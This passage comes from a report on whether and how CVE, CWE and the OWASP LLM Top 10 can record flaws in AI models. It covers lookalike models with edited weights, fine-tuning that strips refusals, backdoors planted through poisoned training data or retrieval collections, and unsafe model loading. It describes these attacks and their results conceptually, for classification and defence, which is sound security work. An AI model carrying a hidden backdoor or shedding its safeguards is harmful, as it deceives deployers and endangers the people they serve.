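A CNA could instead name the lookalike as the affected product, but the rules do not mention lookalikes. Under one rule, "general purpose deliberately malicious code" must never count as a vulnerability. Under another, a product modified to become malicious may count. The lookalike could fall under either. It is a legitimate model that the attacker modified, but it has never had a legitimate version under its new name, and its publisher has no interest in repairing it. It is also not general-purpose malicious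 code in any ordinary sense, since it doesn't attack the computer that runs it.

The allowance for modified products makes most sense when users need to tell bad versions of a product from good ones. They don't need to do that for a lookalike, because every version is bad. The practical response is for the hosting site to remove the page and for deployers to delete their copies. A public identifier could still help deployers who had already built the lookalike into a product, and the advice to assign a number when in doubt gives some support to a CNA willing to do so. But Case A fits poorly because the record would present impersonation as a product flaw. A single false answer, such as one about the moon landing, might not even count as a security impact.

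The result changes if the attacker takes over the supplier's account and replaces the original file. Users would then receive malicious weights from the right page under the right name, as happened with the malicious code in xz, and a record could list the dates on which the bad file was available. Although the edit to the weights could be identical in both situations, whether CVE can record it properly depends on whose name the file carries.

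Mithril Security's PoisonGPT demonstration would probably have failed to qualify for a CVE number for a separate reason. CNAs must not assign numbers to vulnerabilities created deliberately for teaching or research. One example in the rules is WebGoat, an OWASP practice application that contains flaws on purpose.

### Safeguard removal and case B

The holder in case B, who fine-tunes a downloaded model until it stops refusing, already had complete control over the copy. Changing it gives them no access to anyone else's system. Under the rules, CNAs should not treat an authorised user's well-documented changes to a product's configuration, or to the product as it runs, as vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning isn't quite a configuration change, but it is a normal and documented use of open weights.

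A holder who breaks the licence may not count as authorised, but case B still lacks the impact CVE requires, because the harm falls on people the holder later targets with the model's help. CVE doesn't track that kind of harm, just as it doesn't list criminals' ability to use a web browser as a vulnerability.

The rules on physical attacks suggest one way case B could qualify. CNAs should not record such attacks unless the product has a feature, or its supplier makes a claim, specifically meant to defend against them. An example is a device that starts only with components it recognises as good. A supplier that advertised an open-weight model's safeguards as able to survive fine-tuning would be making a comparable claim, and an easy way to defeat them might deserve a CVE number. Without such a claim, case B falls outside CVE, because removing safeguards from one's own copy does not defeat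 a protection the supplier promised.

A customer who strips safeguards through a supplier's paid fine-tuning service does violate a security policy, or something close to one, because the altered model runs on the supplier's machines under the supplier's terms. Whether that leads to a CVE record depends largely on what the supplier's policy covers.

### A thought experiment with algorithms and models

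NVIDIA's argument is about which flaws should receive CVE numbers. Spring and colleagues, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws did receive them. The institute runs the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established group that handles vulnerability reports and is a CNA. The researchers followed two imaginary records through the six stages of vulnerability management, from discovery to response.

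One record covered an algorithm, gradient descent. CERT had published a note warning that classifiers trained with it will misclassify inputs that an attacker has designed to fool them. The other record covered individual models. Other researchers had designed a T-shirt whose pattern stopped two image-recognition models from detecting the person wearing it, and Spring and colleagues called the imaginary record "CVE-tee".

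| Stage | Number for an algorithm | Number for an individual model |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers who attack machine learning become vulnerability finders overnight | Every released model has an open record, because none withstands an attacker who knows its defences |
| Report intake | The CVSS score comes out at the maximum, 10.0 | Far more reports arrive, most of them probably scoring above 9.0 |
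| Analysis | The root cause and the remedy are open research problems | The root cause is still unknown, but analysts can plan for a specific threat |
| Coordination | No supplier owns the algorithm, and no list shows which products use it | No list shows which products contain the model, and researchers may become less willing to share models |
| Disclosure | Academics publish without warning, while security teams expect notice | The same conflict arises |
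| Response | Scanners can't find affected systems, and advice stays general | Affected systems are still hard to find, but advice can be specific |

The advice for CVE-tee could include using infrared cameras, because a deceptive heat pattern would be much harder to make than a printed shirt. For gradient descent in general, the researchers could suggest only broad precautions, such as filtering inputs or monitoring the system.

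Spring and colleagues also checked the gradient-descent note against the CNA rules of the time and concluded that it qualified for a CVE number. Some of CERT's own analysts disagreed. They saw the problem as a type of weakness, better suited to the CWE list, because nobody owned gradient descent and many systems never expose their models to an attacker's inputs. Many organisations also require staff to fix anything with a CVE number promptly, which would be impossible here. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation for or against numbers, but thought that assigning them might start useful conversations between machine-learning researchers and security teams, who lacked a common vocabulary.

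Their estimate of the number of records has held up less well. They expected that assigning CVE numbers to models would add no more than several hundred records a year, even though they thought one widely used algorithm could produce a great many vulnerable models. Model-sharing sites have grown enormously since 2020, and recording every model that a crafted input can fool would now produce far more records than that.

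Both examples involve an unaltered model and a hostile input, so their lessons apply less directly to case C. The backdoor in a poisoned model has a cause that investigators can at least in principle identify, and other models do not share it merely because they use the same algorithm. A record for that model would not imply one for every other model. Responding would still be difficult, because a security team has to find out which of its products contain the model and then address the problem.

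### What counts as a repair

Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the vulnerable system, from a mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. Django's added check was a fix.

Suppose a supplier finds a backdoor in version 1.0 of an open-weight model. It removes the poisoned pages from the training data, retrains from random weights and releases version 1.1. A CVE record can list version 1.1 as the fix. But almost every weight will be different, and so will many answers unrelated to the backdoor. A deployer has to test its whole product again, whereas a site owner who installed Django's patch could expect other functions to stay the same.

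Fine-tuning version 1.0 on clean examples costs far less than retraining, but the experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on whether backdoors survive it. A supplier that knows the trigger can test whether it still works, but can't test for triggers it doesn't know about. If a fix is incomplete, the CVE Program's rules let a CNA assign a new number for what remains or keep the old one. A filter that blocks the known trigger would be a mitigation, but anyone with the weights could run them without it.

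The supplier might withdraw the model. Under Spring and colleagues' definition, this counts as a fix for a deployer that stops using it. Withdrawal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. Old software has the same problem, since sites go on running versions of Django that its developers no longer support. Unlike a downloaded model, though, an old copy of Django usually still carries its name and version number, so a scanner can recognise it.

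A copy of a model may be hard to recognise. Users often quantise models, storing the weights with fewer bits per number to save memory, which changes the file's checksum and may leave the backdoor working. They also fine-tune models and release them under new names. "Affected version" can still have an exact meaning for the supplier's original file, which a record could identify by name, version and checksum. But someone would have to test each derived copy to find out whether it is affected. In a CVE record, a CNA can mark a product as "unknown" when it suspects a problem that nobody has investigated, and it can keep that status permanently if necessary. A complete record for a popular model might list one affected version, one fixed version and thousands of derived copies marked "unknown".

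Counting the vulnerabilities is also difficult. CNAs must use a single CVE ID for products that are vulnerable because they share the same code, and should use separate IDs for products that don't share it. A fine-tuned copy starts from its parent's weights, so a single ID seems the natural choice for both models, although weights are not code. A model trained only on another model's outputs may inherit a behaviour without copying any weights, which suggests a separate ID.

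The rule works poorly when two suppliers collect the same poisoned web page. Their models might respond to the same trigger while sharing no weights. Giving each model its own record would follow the rule but hide the common cause. Spring and colleagues raised the possibility of giving a training dataset a CVE number but left the question open. Numbering the dataset could be more useful when it is public and many developers use it, because one record would warn everyone who had trained on it. The dataset's maintainers could also remove the poisoned pages and release a fixed version, which is much closer to an ordinary patch than retraining a model is.

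The supplier of a closed model replaces the weights on its own machines, and deployers have nothing to install. CVE has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, so a record is still possible, and it can give dates in place of version numbers. A deployer could use those dates to see when its product might have returned manipulated answers.

### How CNAs handle models now

The CVE Program set up a working group on AI in August 2024. By January 2025 the group was trying to clarify terminology and set limits on when CNAs should assign CVE numbers, according to board minutes (CVE Program, 2025). By late May a draft of its guidance was circulating and the group was planning tags for AI-related records, according to later minutes (CVE Program, 2025).

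On 1 October the board discussed a draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI in them. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the playbook focuses on unsafe model loading and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Neither involves changing a model's weights. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, but it allows for exceptions. Board members asked for clearer guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit.

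Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* reports that the group had earlier distinguished prompts that only get past a detector, which would generally not qualify for a CVE number, from those that produce a familiar security weakness, such as hidden functionality or exposure of personal data, which could. Applying a test based on consequences to poisoning would favour assigning a CVE number to a backdoor that runs commands. The August 2026 revision of the CNA rules made no change specific to models, so CNAs still have to judge such cases under the general definition.

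Suppliers have begun to set their own limits on which flaws get CVE numbers. OpenAI's November 2025 policy on numbering flaws that outsiders report in its products excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", which include jailbreaks, false statements and ways around its usage policies (OpenAI, 2025). The policy directs people to other channels for reporting these. OpenAI generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers.

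A customer who used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove safeguards would therefore be unlikely to get a CVE number for the method, both because the method bypasses a policy and because the model runs on OpenAI's servers. A backdoor in weights that OpenAI had released would be harder to classify. It appears as model behaviour, which the policy excludes, but it could also compromise the integrity of something OpenAI distributes, which the policy covers.

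OpenAI's refusal would not necessarily be final. When a CNA declines to assign a CVE number to a flaw that is already public, the decision passes to a supervising body. If that body finds a vulnerability, the CVE Program's rules require it to direct another CNA to assign the number. A researcher with good evidence of a backdoor could therefore take the case further after a supplier refuses to record it.

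People sometimes cite an early record, CVE-2019-20634, as a CVE for a model. It concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter that used machine learning to score incoming mail and wrote the scores into the headers of the messages it delivered. Researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected enough of these scores to train a copy of the model, then studied the copy to learn which words would help a malicious email get through. The record names the filter as the affected product and uses a date, 8 September 2019, where a version number would normally go.

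The attack exploited what a model had learned, so the record shows that a CNA was willing to accept such a case. The record is weaker evidence that a model can itself be the vulnerable product. Proofpoint was using the weights it intended to use, and the researchers succeeded because the filter revealed its scores in the headers. Removing the scores would have closed that route without retraining, and NVIDIA would also look for the flaw in their exposure.

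## Attacks, weaknesses and what CWE lists for machine learning

Every CVE record has to give the type of flaw, preferably as an entry on the CWE list. A CNA that accepted a poisoned model as vulnerable would therefore need a CWE entry for it. CWE entries describe flaws in a product, so "data poisoning", which is an attack, would not qualify.

### Attack, weakness and vulnerability

People often use one phrase, such as "SQL injection", for an attack, a weakness and a vulnerability. The attack is what a visitor does, such as typing database commands into a field meant for a name. The weakness is the mistake that lets the attack work. In SQL injection, a program builds a command from outside input without first making that input harmless, which CWE lists as CWE-89. A vulnerability is an exploitable instance of a weakness in a particular product, such as the unchecked `_connector` argument in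 Django.

A weakness can exist before anyone has found a way to exploit it. A Cisco blog post about CWE and AI defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* says that information about weaknesses helps explain what allowed a problem, in addition to the vulnerability information that shows where it has appeared.

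A developer can't tell from an attack's name what to change. Poisoning might succeed because a supplier never considered where its training text came from, because its filters were poor, or because it tested the finished model too narrowly. Each of these mistakes needs a different remedy. One mistake can also allow several attacks. A deployer that never checks the origin of its model files could end up with edited weights, a backdoored model or a file that runs an attacker's code.

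### The AI entries in April 2026

On 30 April 2026, MITRE published *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (CWE-1448), a selection of entries for people who build or buy AI products, as part of version 4.20 of the CWE list. It contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then on the list. Sixteen of the 17 descriptions begin with "The product" and state what the product does wrong, while the other begins with "The web server".

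Thirteen of the entries are general software weaknesses, such as running with more privileges than a task needs. The other four are specific to AI.

| Entry | The mistake | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | The product doesn't properly detect or handle inputs, such as images, that someone has altered to make it recognise the wrong thing | Input |
| CWE-1426 | The product doesn't adequately check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | Output |
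| CWE-1427 | The product builds prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model from telling users' input from the developer's instructions | Input |
| CWE-1434 | The product runs a generative model with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs | Settings |

CWE-1434 covers settings that are separate from the weights, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. All four mistakes concern the use of a finished model, not where its training data came from or whether someone has altered its weights.

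The count of 17 entries out of 944 is weak evidence that CWE covers AI poorly, because flaws in AI products can fall under entries outside the selection. SQL injection, which was the flaw in LiteLLM, isn't among the 17, but according to Cisco, MITRE added AI-related examples to its entry in 2024. The stronger evidence of a gap is that even the entries written or adapted for AI don't cover poisoned training data or altered weights.

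A CNA can't label a poisoned model simply as an AI weakness, because MITRE prohibits using the selection itself, or either of its two groups, as the type of a real flaw. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* advises people to decide whether a weakness is unique to AI or is a general one found in AI software. Even if it is unique, a more abstract entry on the main list might apply.

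### What version 5.0 changed

The next major version followed that October. MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) lists 16 new weaknesses across software and hardware, so the April counts may not hold for the current version.

Entries could already state that a mistake tends to arise during a particular phase of a product's development, such as design or installation. Version 5.0 also lets them name phases specific to AI, both for the mistake and for ways of detecting or reducing the problem. MITRE publishes a parallel version, 4.21, for tools that can't yet read the new format, though some of the added detail appears there only as notes.

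CWE-1427, about prompts, is one entry that uses the new phases. CIRCL's copy of the entry, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists training as a phase in which the weakness can arise if developers don't prepare the model for malicious inputs. It recommends training the model with examples that teach it to disregard such inputs, and testing it again each time the weights change.

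CWE-1427 brings training into CWE, but its mistake is a developer leaving out protective examples, whereas in case C an outsider gets harmful ones in. The entry also warns that a product's configuration might allow unintended manipulation of "model parameters", which could equally mean weights or settings such as temperature.

### Whether the line between control and data matters

MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses behind them, a problem its AI working group has discussed many times. Much of the available research describes attacks or the design of AI systems, and efforts to identify the underlying weaknesses are at an early stage.

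Part of the difficulty may be that AI blurs the distinction between control (the instructions that direct a program) and data (the material it works on), which software security has long relied on. Cisco notes that AI systems generally don't keep the two apart, and argues that this makes their weaknesses harder to find and manage. MITRE thinks the distinction matters less for CWE than AI researchers suppose, because most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, largely regardless of whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. The disagreement is between organisations that have worked together, since a Cisco subsidiary helped lead MITRE's working group.

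SQL injection supports MITRE's view. It makes a database run a visitor's data as commands, and CWE has described that weakness for years without a new theory. MITRE classifies CWE-1427 as a more specific form of command injection, a weakness far older than language models.

A web developer can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate the two. According to the CWE-1427 entry, a model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

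Pre-training goes further, because its purpose is to let data shape behaviour. A web page is data when a crawler saves it, but after training it has helped set the weights that direct the model. A supplier can't mark the page "data only" and still train on it. MITRE's approach can still identify the result, because a model that responds to a trigger planted by an outsider is behaving insecurely whatever the cause, but it doesn't establish what the supplier should have done differently.

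### Flaws in opening a model file

Some attacks that use a model file, such as those that exploit unsafe model loading, fit CWE exactly. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, has traditionally saved them with pickle, Python's format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. Loading a stranger's file can therefore give the stranger control of the machine before the model processes any prompts.

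PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has a `weights_only` option that is supposed to restrict a file to model weights and a few other harmless types of data. A flaw, CVE-2025-32434, allowed a malicious file to run code even with that option on. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

The matching entry is CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", one of the 13 general entries in MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI*. CWE-502 covers products that rebuild objects from untrusted data without making sure the result is valid, and one of its alternative names is "unpickling". The mistake is in a particular function, other developers can avoid repeating it, and a PyTorch user can remove it by upgrading.

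Upgrading to PyTorch 2.6.0 doesn't protect against altered weights. A backdoored model still loads without error and behaves as it did in 2.5.1. Conversely, a file that exploits a loading flaw may contain sound weights. OWASP groups loading flaws with poisoning, and people call both kinds of file "malicious models", but protecting against one doesn't protect against the other.

### Finding an entry for case A

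In case A, a deployer builds a product on a lookalike model whose weights an attacker has edited. CWE has no entry for weight editing and by its own logic doesn't need one, because it lists weaknesses and weight editing is an attack. The deployer's mistake was not noticing that the file came from someone else.

CWE-345, "Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity", describes that well, but the entry is very broad. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-3446* (2026), a record in another vulnerability database, the organisation behind Python used CWE-345 for a text decoder that could stop partway through its input and ignore the rest. A security team that saw only the CWE number could not tell that bug from a false fact planted in a model.

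CWE-353, "Missing Support for Integrity Check", fits less well because it concerns ways of sending data that include no checksum or similar means of detecting changes in transit. The lookalike reaches the deployer exactly as the attacker uploaded it, and it will match any checksum given on the fake page. Only a checksum from the real supplier would expose the substitution, so the problem is still one of authenticity.

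CWE-829, "Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere", was written for products that take in executable functionality, such as a code library, from a source outside their developers' intended control. Unlike CWE-345, it captures the fact that the deployer has let an outside party decide part of what its product does. MITRE's emphasis on behaviour favours a reading loose enough to include weights, since they determine what the product does as surely as a library would, though a strict reader could object that weights are not executable.

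CWE-345 and CWE-829 together describe the deployer's mistake reasonably well. They would apply equally if the lookalike were an exact, harmless copy of the original, so they don't describe what the attacker changed. The usual remedy, checking the supplier's signature, establishes who released a file, but a deployer still has to test the model to learn how it behaves.

### Finding an entry for case B

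Case B is harder to express as a weakness. A holder fine-tunes a downloaded model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The holder knows where the model came from and chose the new examples, so nobody has failed to check authenticity. An integrity check would detect the change, but only the holder, who made the change, would see the result.

Written in CWE's usual form, the complaint might be that "the product relies on safeguards that its holder can remove". The nearest entry is probably CWE-602, which covers a server that relies on software on a user's machine to protect the server. An online shop makes this mistake if it charges whatever price the customer's browser sends, and can fix it by calculating the price on its own server.

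A supplier of a closed model does something similar by keeping the weights and filters on its own machines. A supplier of open weights has no server to move the safeguards to, and the people who need protection are third parties, not the supplier. The only complete fix would be to withhold the weights. Recording case B as a weakness would therefore come close to treating open release as a mistake, and a list of programming errors is a poor place for that policy judgement.

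A paid fine-tuning service is a simpler case. If it accepts examples that remove a model's safeguards, the supplier has failed to screen its customers' input, which is a kind of mistake CWE has long described. The supplier can improve that screening.

### Finding an entry for case C

In case C, an outsider publishes web pages designed to create a backdoor, and a supplier's crawler collects them. CWE-345 doesn't fit, because the pages are authentic. They come from the addresses the crawler recorded and contain what their publisher intended. CWE-353 doesn't fit either, because nobody altered the pages in transit.

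A slightly different attack would fit CWE-353 quite well. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages separately. An attacker who buys an address after its owner lets it expire can change what later users receive. If the dataset's makers published a checksum for every page, users could detect the change. No single CWE entry could cover all poisoning, because different ways of poisoning data depend on different mistakes.

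CWE-829 is a closer match for case C, since strangers' text influences the model's behaviour. But this is true of every model trained on the public web, whether or not anyone has poisoned it, so a deployer couldn't use the label to choose between two such models, nor could a supplier use it to work out which of its practices to change.

The best match for a backdoor in a model is CWE-912, "Hidden Functionality", which describes the result of the attack. It covers a product with functions that are undocumented, outside its specification and not reachable in any way obvious to its users. A backdoor that responds to a secret phrase meets all three conditions. A precedent from ordinary software is the xz backdoor, which Red Hat filed under CWE-506, "Embedded Malicious Code", a narrower entry in the same family. CWE-912 suits a model better because it doesn't require the hidden part to be code.

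Hidden functionality is a loose fit for a backdoor because suppliers never specify everything a model should do. A harmless ability that nobody expected, such as translating a language the supplier never tested, could also count. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) would have to rely on the harm the backdoor does to tell the two apart.

### The argument that AI systems are software systems

In 2023, Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring argued in a piece for CISA, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, that AI is a kind of software and that its makers should meet the same security standards. Spring had also been first author of the thought experiment about CVE numbers for algorithms and models. He returned to the theme in *AI Systems Are Software Systems*, a talk at a 2026 conference on vulnerability management. MITRE cites both works alongside its AI entries.

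On this view, security teams should apply the practices and catalogues they already have before inventing new ones. This has some support from MITRE, which observes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve weaknesses common to most kinds of software. NVIDIA reasons similarly about attempts to copy a model.

Public reports, however, are limited evidence of how common poisoned models are. People report what they can find and demonstrate, and scanners and bug-bounty programmes are much better at finding a missing check in code than a trigger hidden among billions of weights. Poisoned models would therefore produce few reports whether they were rare or just hard to detect.

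Case C is a harder test of the argument. A deployer builds the poisoned model into an agent that works on customers' computers, and the trigger makes the agent run an attacker's command. The deployer's product may then have two weaknesses that CWE already lists: acting on the model's output without checking it (CWE-1426) and running with more privileges than it needs (CWE-250, which MITRE also calls "excessive agency"). The deployer can limit the damage, even without knowing about the backdoor, by confining the agent to a few folders and requiring approval for risky commands.

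That is a substantial point in favour of Lai and Spring's position. Ordinary precautions work against backdoors that nobody has discovered, and a deployer can take them today. They are less effective when the harmful action resembles the agent's normal work. An agent used to install software has to be able to run installation commands, and a check on its output may be unable to detect that one package is the attacker's. A model that gives false medical advice when triggered doesn't need any privileges to do so.

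The argument is also less useful on the supplier's side. Case C involves no malicious code like that in xz, and the supplier's crawler, filters and training program may all have worked as intended. But a supplier's choices still affect the risk, including which sites to crawl, how strictly to filter and what to test before release. Some of those choices will be worse than others, even if none gives complete protection, so the supplier may still have made a mistake and CWE may be wrong to have nothing to list.

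CWE's rules allow an entry about such choices. MITRE expects a "base"-level entry to be detailed enough to provide specific methods of detection and prevention. A base-level entry on training data would be hard to write at present, because poisoned examples have passed both web filters and a monitor like those used in production. The more abstract "class" level is less demanding. CWE-1039, on deceptive inputs to recognition systems, is a class-level entry, and researchers have no complete defence against that problem either. A similar entry could cover products whose developers do not adequately detect or handle poisoned training data, and MITRE could record the precautions that help under the training phase added in version 5.0.

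Such an entry would apply to some degree to every model trained on web text, so it would be little help in deciding which products to fix first. But CWE was designed mainly to help developers avoid repeating mistakes, and for that purpose, the fact that a weakness is widespread is a reason to list it. Adding the entry would also be consistent with treating AI as software, since CWE has grown throughout its history by adding mistakes that earlier versions did not describe.

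## Poisoning and supply chain in the OWASP lists

CWE has no entry for poisoned training data, but OWASP has counted it among the ten main risks to language-model applications since 2023. A Top 10 category can be far broader than a CWE entry because OWASP uses it to warn developers about a risk and doesn't have to identify one specific mistake. OWASP's lists therefore include altered models, but group them with problems that need quite different defences.

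### The nearest web category

The Top 10 for web applications has a category that sounds related, A08:2025, "Software or Data Integrity Failures". Indusface's *OWASP A08:2025* describes the failure as unverified trust in open-source libraries, automatic updates, build pipelines and outside services. The category dates from 2021, when OWASP's *A08:2021* defined it as making assumptions about updates, critical data and pipelines "without verifying integrity". OWASP grouped ten CWE entries under it, including CWE-829, which partly describes case A, and CWE-502, which covers unsafe model loading. MITRE lists the 2025 version in CWE as *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A08:2025* but prohibits using it to classify a real flaw, so a CNA still has to pick a narrower entry.

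A deployer who takes the lookalike in case A without checking it has made the mistake A08 describes. A08 doesn't cover cases B and C, for the same reasons that CWE's entries on authenticity and integrity don't.

Case A also fits A03, "Software Supply Chain Failures", which WSO2's *OWASP Top 10* shows as a separate category in the same 2025 list. Indusface's description of A08 also mentions supply chain tampering. OWASP's categories for bad components and failed integrity checks overlap for ordinary software, and the same overlap appears in its list for language models.

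### Three editions of the LLM list

OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026. Each edition has covered poisoning, outside suppliers and model theft. Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, traces the headings for these topics from one edition to the next.

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning |
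| Models and data from others | LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | LLM03 Supply Chain | LLM04 Supply Chain |
| Theft of a model | LLM10 Model Theft | Part of LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | Part of LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |

The numbers are ranks, so an entry's number can change between editions. In a security report, "LLM04" without a year could refer to poisoning, supply chain or, in the 2023 edition, attacks that overload a model. CVE and CWE numbers don't have this problem because each stays with the same flaw or weakness.

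Unbounded Consumption covers applications that let people run a model without adequate limits. Theft belongs there if the thief copies a model by sending it huge numbers of prompts and training another model on the answers. The category fits badly if the thief copies the weight file from a supplier's server, because that theft requires no prompts and limits on them would not prevent it. Someone could file the stolen weights under Sensitive Information Disclosure, which covers proprietary data, but that category covers little of what the thief can do afterwards. As a holder of the weights, the thief can remove the safeguards, as in case B, from a model the supplier never meant to release.

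### What the 2025 poisoning entry covers

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning as manipulating pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. (Embedding turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare passages by meaning.) OWASP classes this as an attack on integrity, and case C clearly fits this description. One scenario in the entry describes a backdoor that leads to hidden command execution, which Hu and colleagues later demonstrated in agents trained on poisoned text.

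The same entry covers unsafe model loading, although OWASP acknowledges that this is a risk "beyond data poisoning" and it needs a different remedy.

Accidental disclosure is a stranger thing to include in LLM04:2025. OWASP's example is users who unknowingly enter sensitive information, which the model may later reveal to someone else. This involves no attacker, and the harm is to confidentiality. A model that repeats a customer's password has memorized its training data too closely. OWASP has a separate entry for such disclosures, so including them here only makes the "LLM04:2025" label less clear.

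The ten recommended defences are just as varied. Several are for whoever trains the model:

- **Tracking where data came from.** OWASP recommends a machine-readable inventory of data and models. If a supplier learns that a website was malicious, the inventory can show which models trained on it. It can't show that the website was malicious in the first place.
- **Version control for datasets.** This exposes changes to data that somebody has already stored. In case C the pages were malicious when the crawler first saved them, so the earliest version contains the poison.
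- **Monitoring the training error.** In the largest run by Souly and colleagues, poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the tokens. Even if the model's error on those tokens had been ten times its usual level, the average over the run would have risen by only about 0.0014%. Checking the error document by document would be more sensitive, but web text contains plenty of odd documents that are harmless.

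The final recommendation, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), applies after training. RAG searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. OWASP suggests it to reduce invented answers. It might also help against the false fact in case A, if the model relies on a correct document over its altered weights. But a backdoor would remain in the weights, and a retrieved document could contain the trigger.

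Attackers can also attack the document collection. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* cites an experiment called PoisonedRAG, in which researchers added to a collection of millions of texts five malicious ones for each question they targeted. The attack succeeded 90% of the time.

### What the 2026 edition changed

Vectra AI quotes the opening definition of the 2026 poisoning entry, which covers cases where "an adversary (or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts". Respan and *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from the security-training company HackerDNA, describe the rest of that entry and the supply chain entry.

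| Point | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Training or embedding data, with a warning about malicious model files | Data or model files |
| Who causes it | Attackers, and users who disclose secrets by accident | An attacker or an unsafe process |
| Where it happens | Pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding | Also retrieval and the distribution of models |
| Fine-tuning that strips safeguards | A scenario under Supply Chain | Part of Data and Model Poisoning |
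| A model that isn't what it claims to be | Supply Chain, as a problem of weak proof of origin | Supply Chain, which now covers substituted models explicitly |
| Repair | No advice on a model that is already poisoned | Recheck the data, then retrain or replace the model |

The new definition fits weight editing much better because it covers manipulated model artefacts, and an edited weight file is clearly one. The 2025 definition covered the result of a ROME attack only through the word "model" in the title, because an attacker who uses ROME plants no data.

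"Unsafe process" covers accidents that change a model's behaviour, which fit this heading better than a leaked password does. For example, a deployer might fine-tune a model on harmless customer-service records and weaken its refusals by mistake. Including such accidents is useful for the deployer, who has to deal with the weakened model whether or not anyone intended it, but less useful for an investigator, because the category no longer indicates whether there is an attacker to look for.

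Because LLM05:2026 includes retrieval, the label is less precise about which repair is needed. Deleting a malicious document from a collection takes minutes and leaves the weights untouched. If the same text had entered pre-training, the supplier might have to train the model again. HackerDNA says "you cannot patch it", which is right for poisoned weights but too pessimistic for a poisoned document collection. A team that receives a finding marked LLM05:2026 has to find out whether it concerns the weights or the document collection.

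According to Respan, OWASP did not split the entry because it decided that thin new categories would fragment the list without any benefit. That is a reasonable choice for a list with only ten places, since a separate heading for weight editing would have displaced a risk that affects more applications.

### PoisonGPT under two headings

OWASP lists PoisonGPT, Mithril Security's edited copy of GPT-J, in two of its 2025 entries. The poisoning entry includes it in its reading list, and *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* presents it as a scenario called "Direct Tampering". OWASP says that some risks appear in both entries and that the supply-chain entry covers the supply-chain aspects of those risks.

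The OWASP scenario describes PoisonGPT as "bypassing Hugging Face safety features by directly changing model parameters". This overstates what happened, because Mithril only uploaded its own copy of the model under a misspelt name.

OWASP's advice differs between the two headings. Under Supply Chain, it tells deployers to use only models from sources they can verify and to check signatures and file hashes. A deployer who compared the file with a hash from EleutherAI would have found the substitution. Under Data and Model Poisoning, most of the advice concerns training data. Mithril's edit involved no training data, and the deployer, who hadn't trained the model, had no datasets to put under version control. The only poisoning defence that could have helped was testing the model and comparing its answers with trusted sources, and only if someone had asked about the moon landing.

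In case C, by contrast, careful work on the training data might have prevented the attack, while hashes and signatures don't help. Even so, OWASP's supply-chain entry includes a scenario much like case C, in which an attacker poisons a public dataset so that models fine-tuned on it favour certain companies.

A case can fall under both headings because Supply Chain covers how a bad model or dataset reached somebody, and Data and Model Poisoning covers what is wrong with it. Case A fits both, so listing it under both is more informative than choosing one. A deployer might also list it under the 2026 entry on Misinformation, which covers wrong answers that are credible enough to influence a decision. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* includes grounding answers in authoritative sources among the defences against misinformation. This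 defence works against a planted fact whether or not the deployer suspects an edit.

The supply-chain entry is also more alert than the web categories to the odd ways in which people assemble models. Fine-tuners often leave the downloaded weights alone and train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. For a matrix of weights W, the adapter supplies two thin matrices, U and V, and the software uses

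W + UV

in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 8, U and V contain 65,536 numbers between them, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. A ROME edit has the same form with rank 1. OWASP warns that a malicious adapter can compromise a sound model. A deployer could check the hash of the main file, find it correct, and still run altered behaviour, so every adapter needs a check of its own.

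OWASP lists two versions of case A together: an attacker can take over a supplier's account or create a similar-looking one. The difference matters for a CVE record, but OWASP's list is for deployers, who receive a bad model either way.

### Safeguard removal and the deceived buyer

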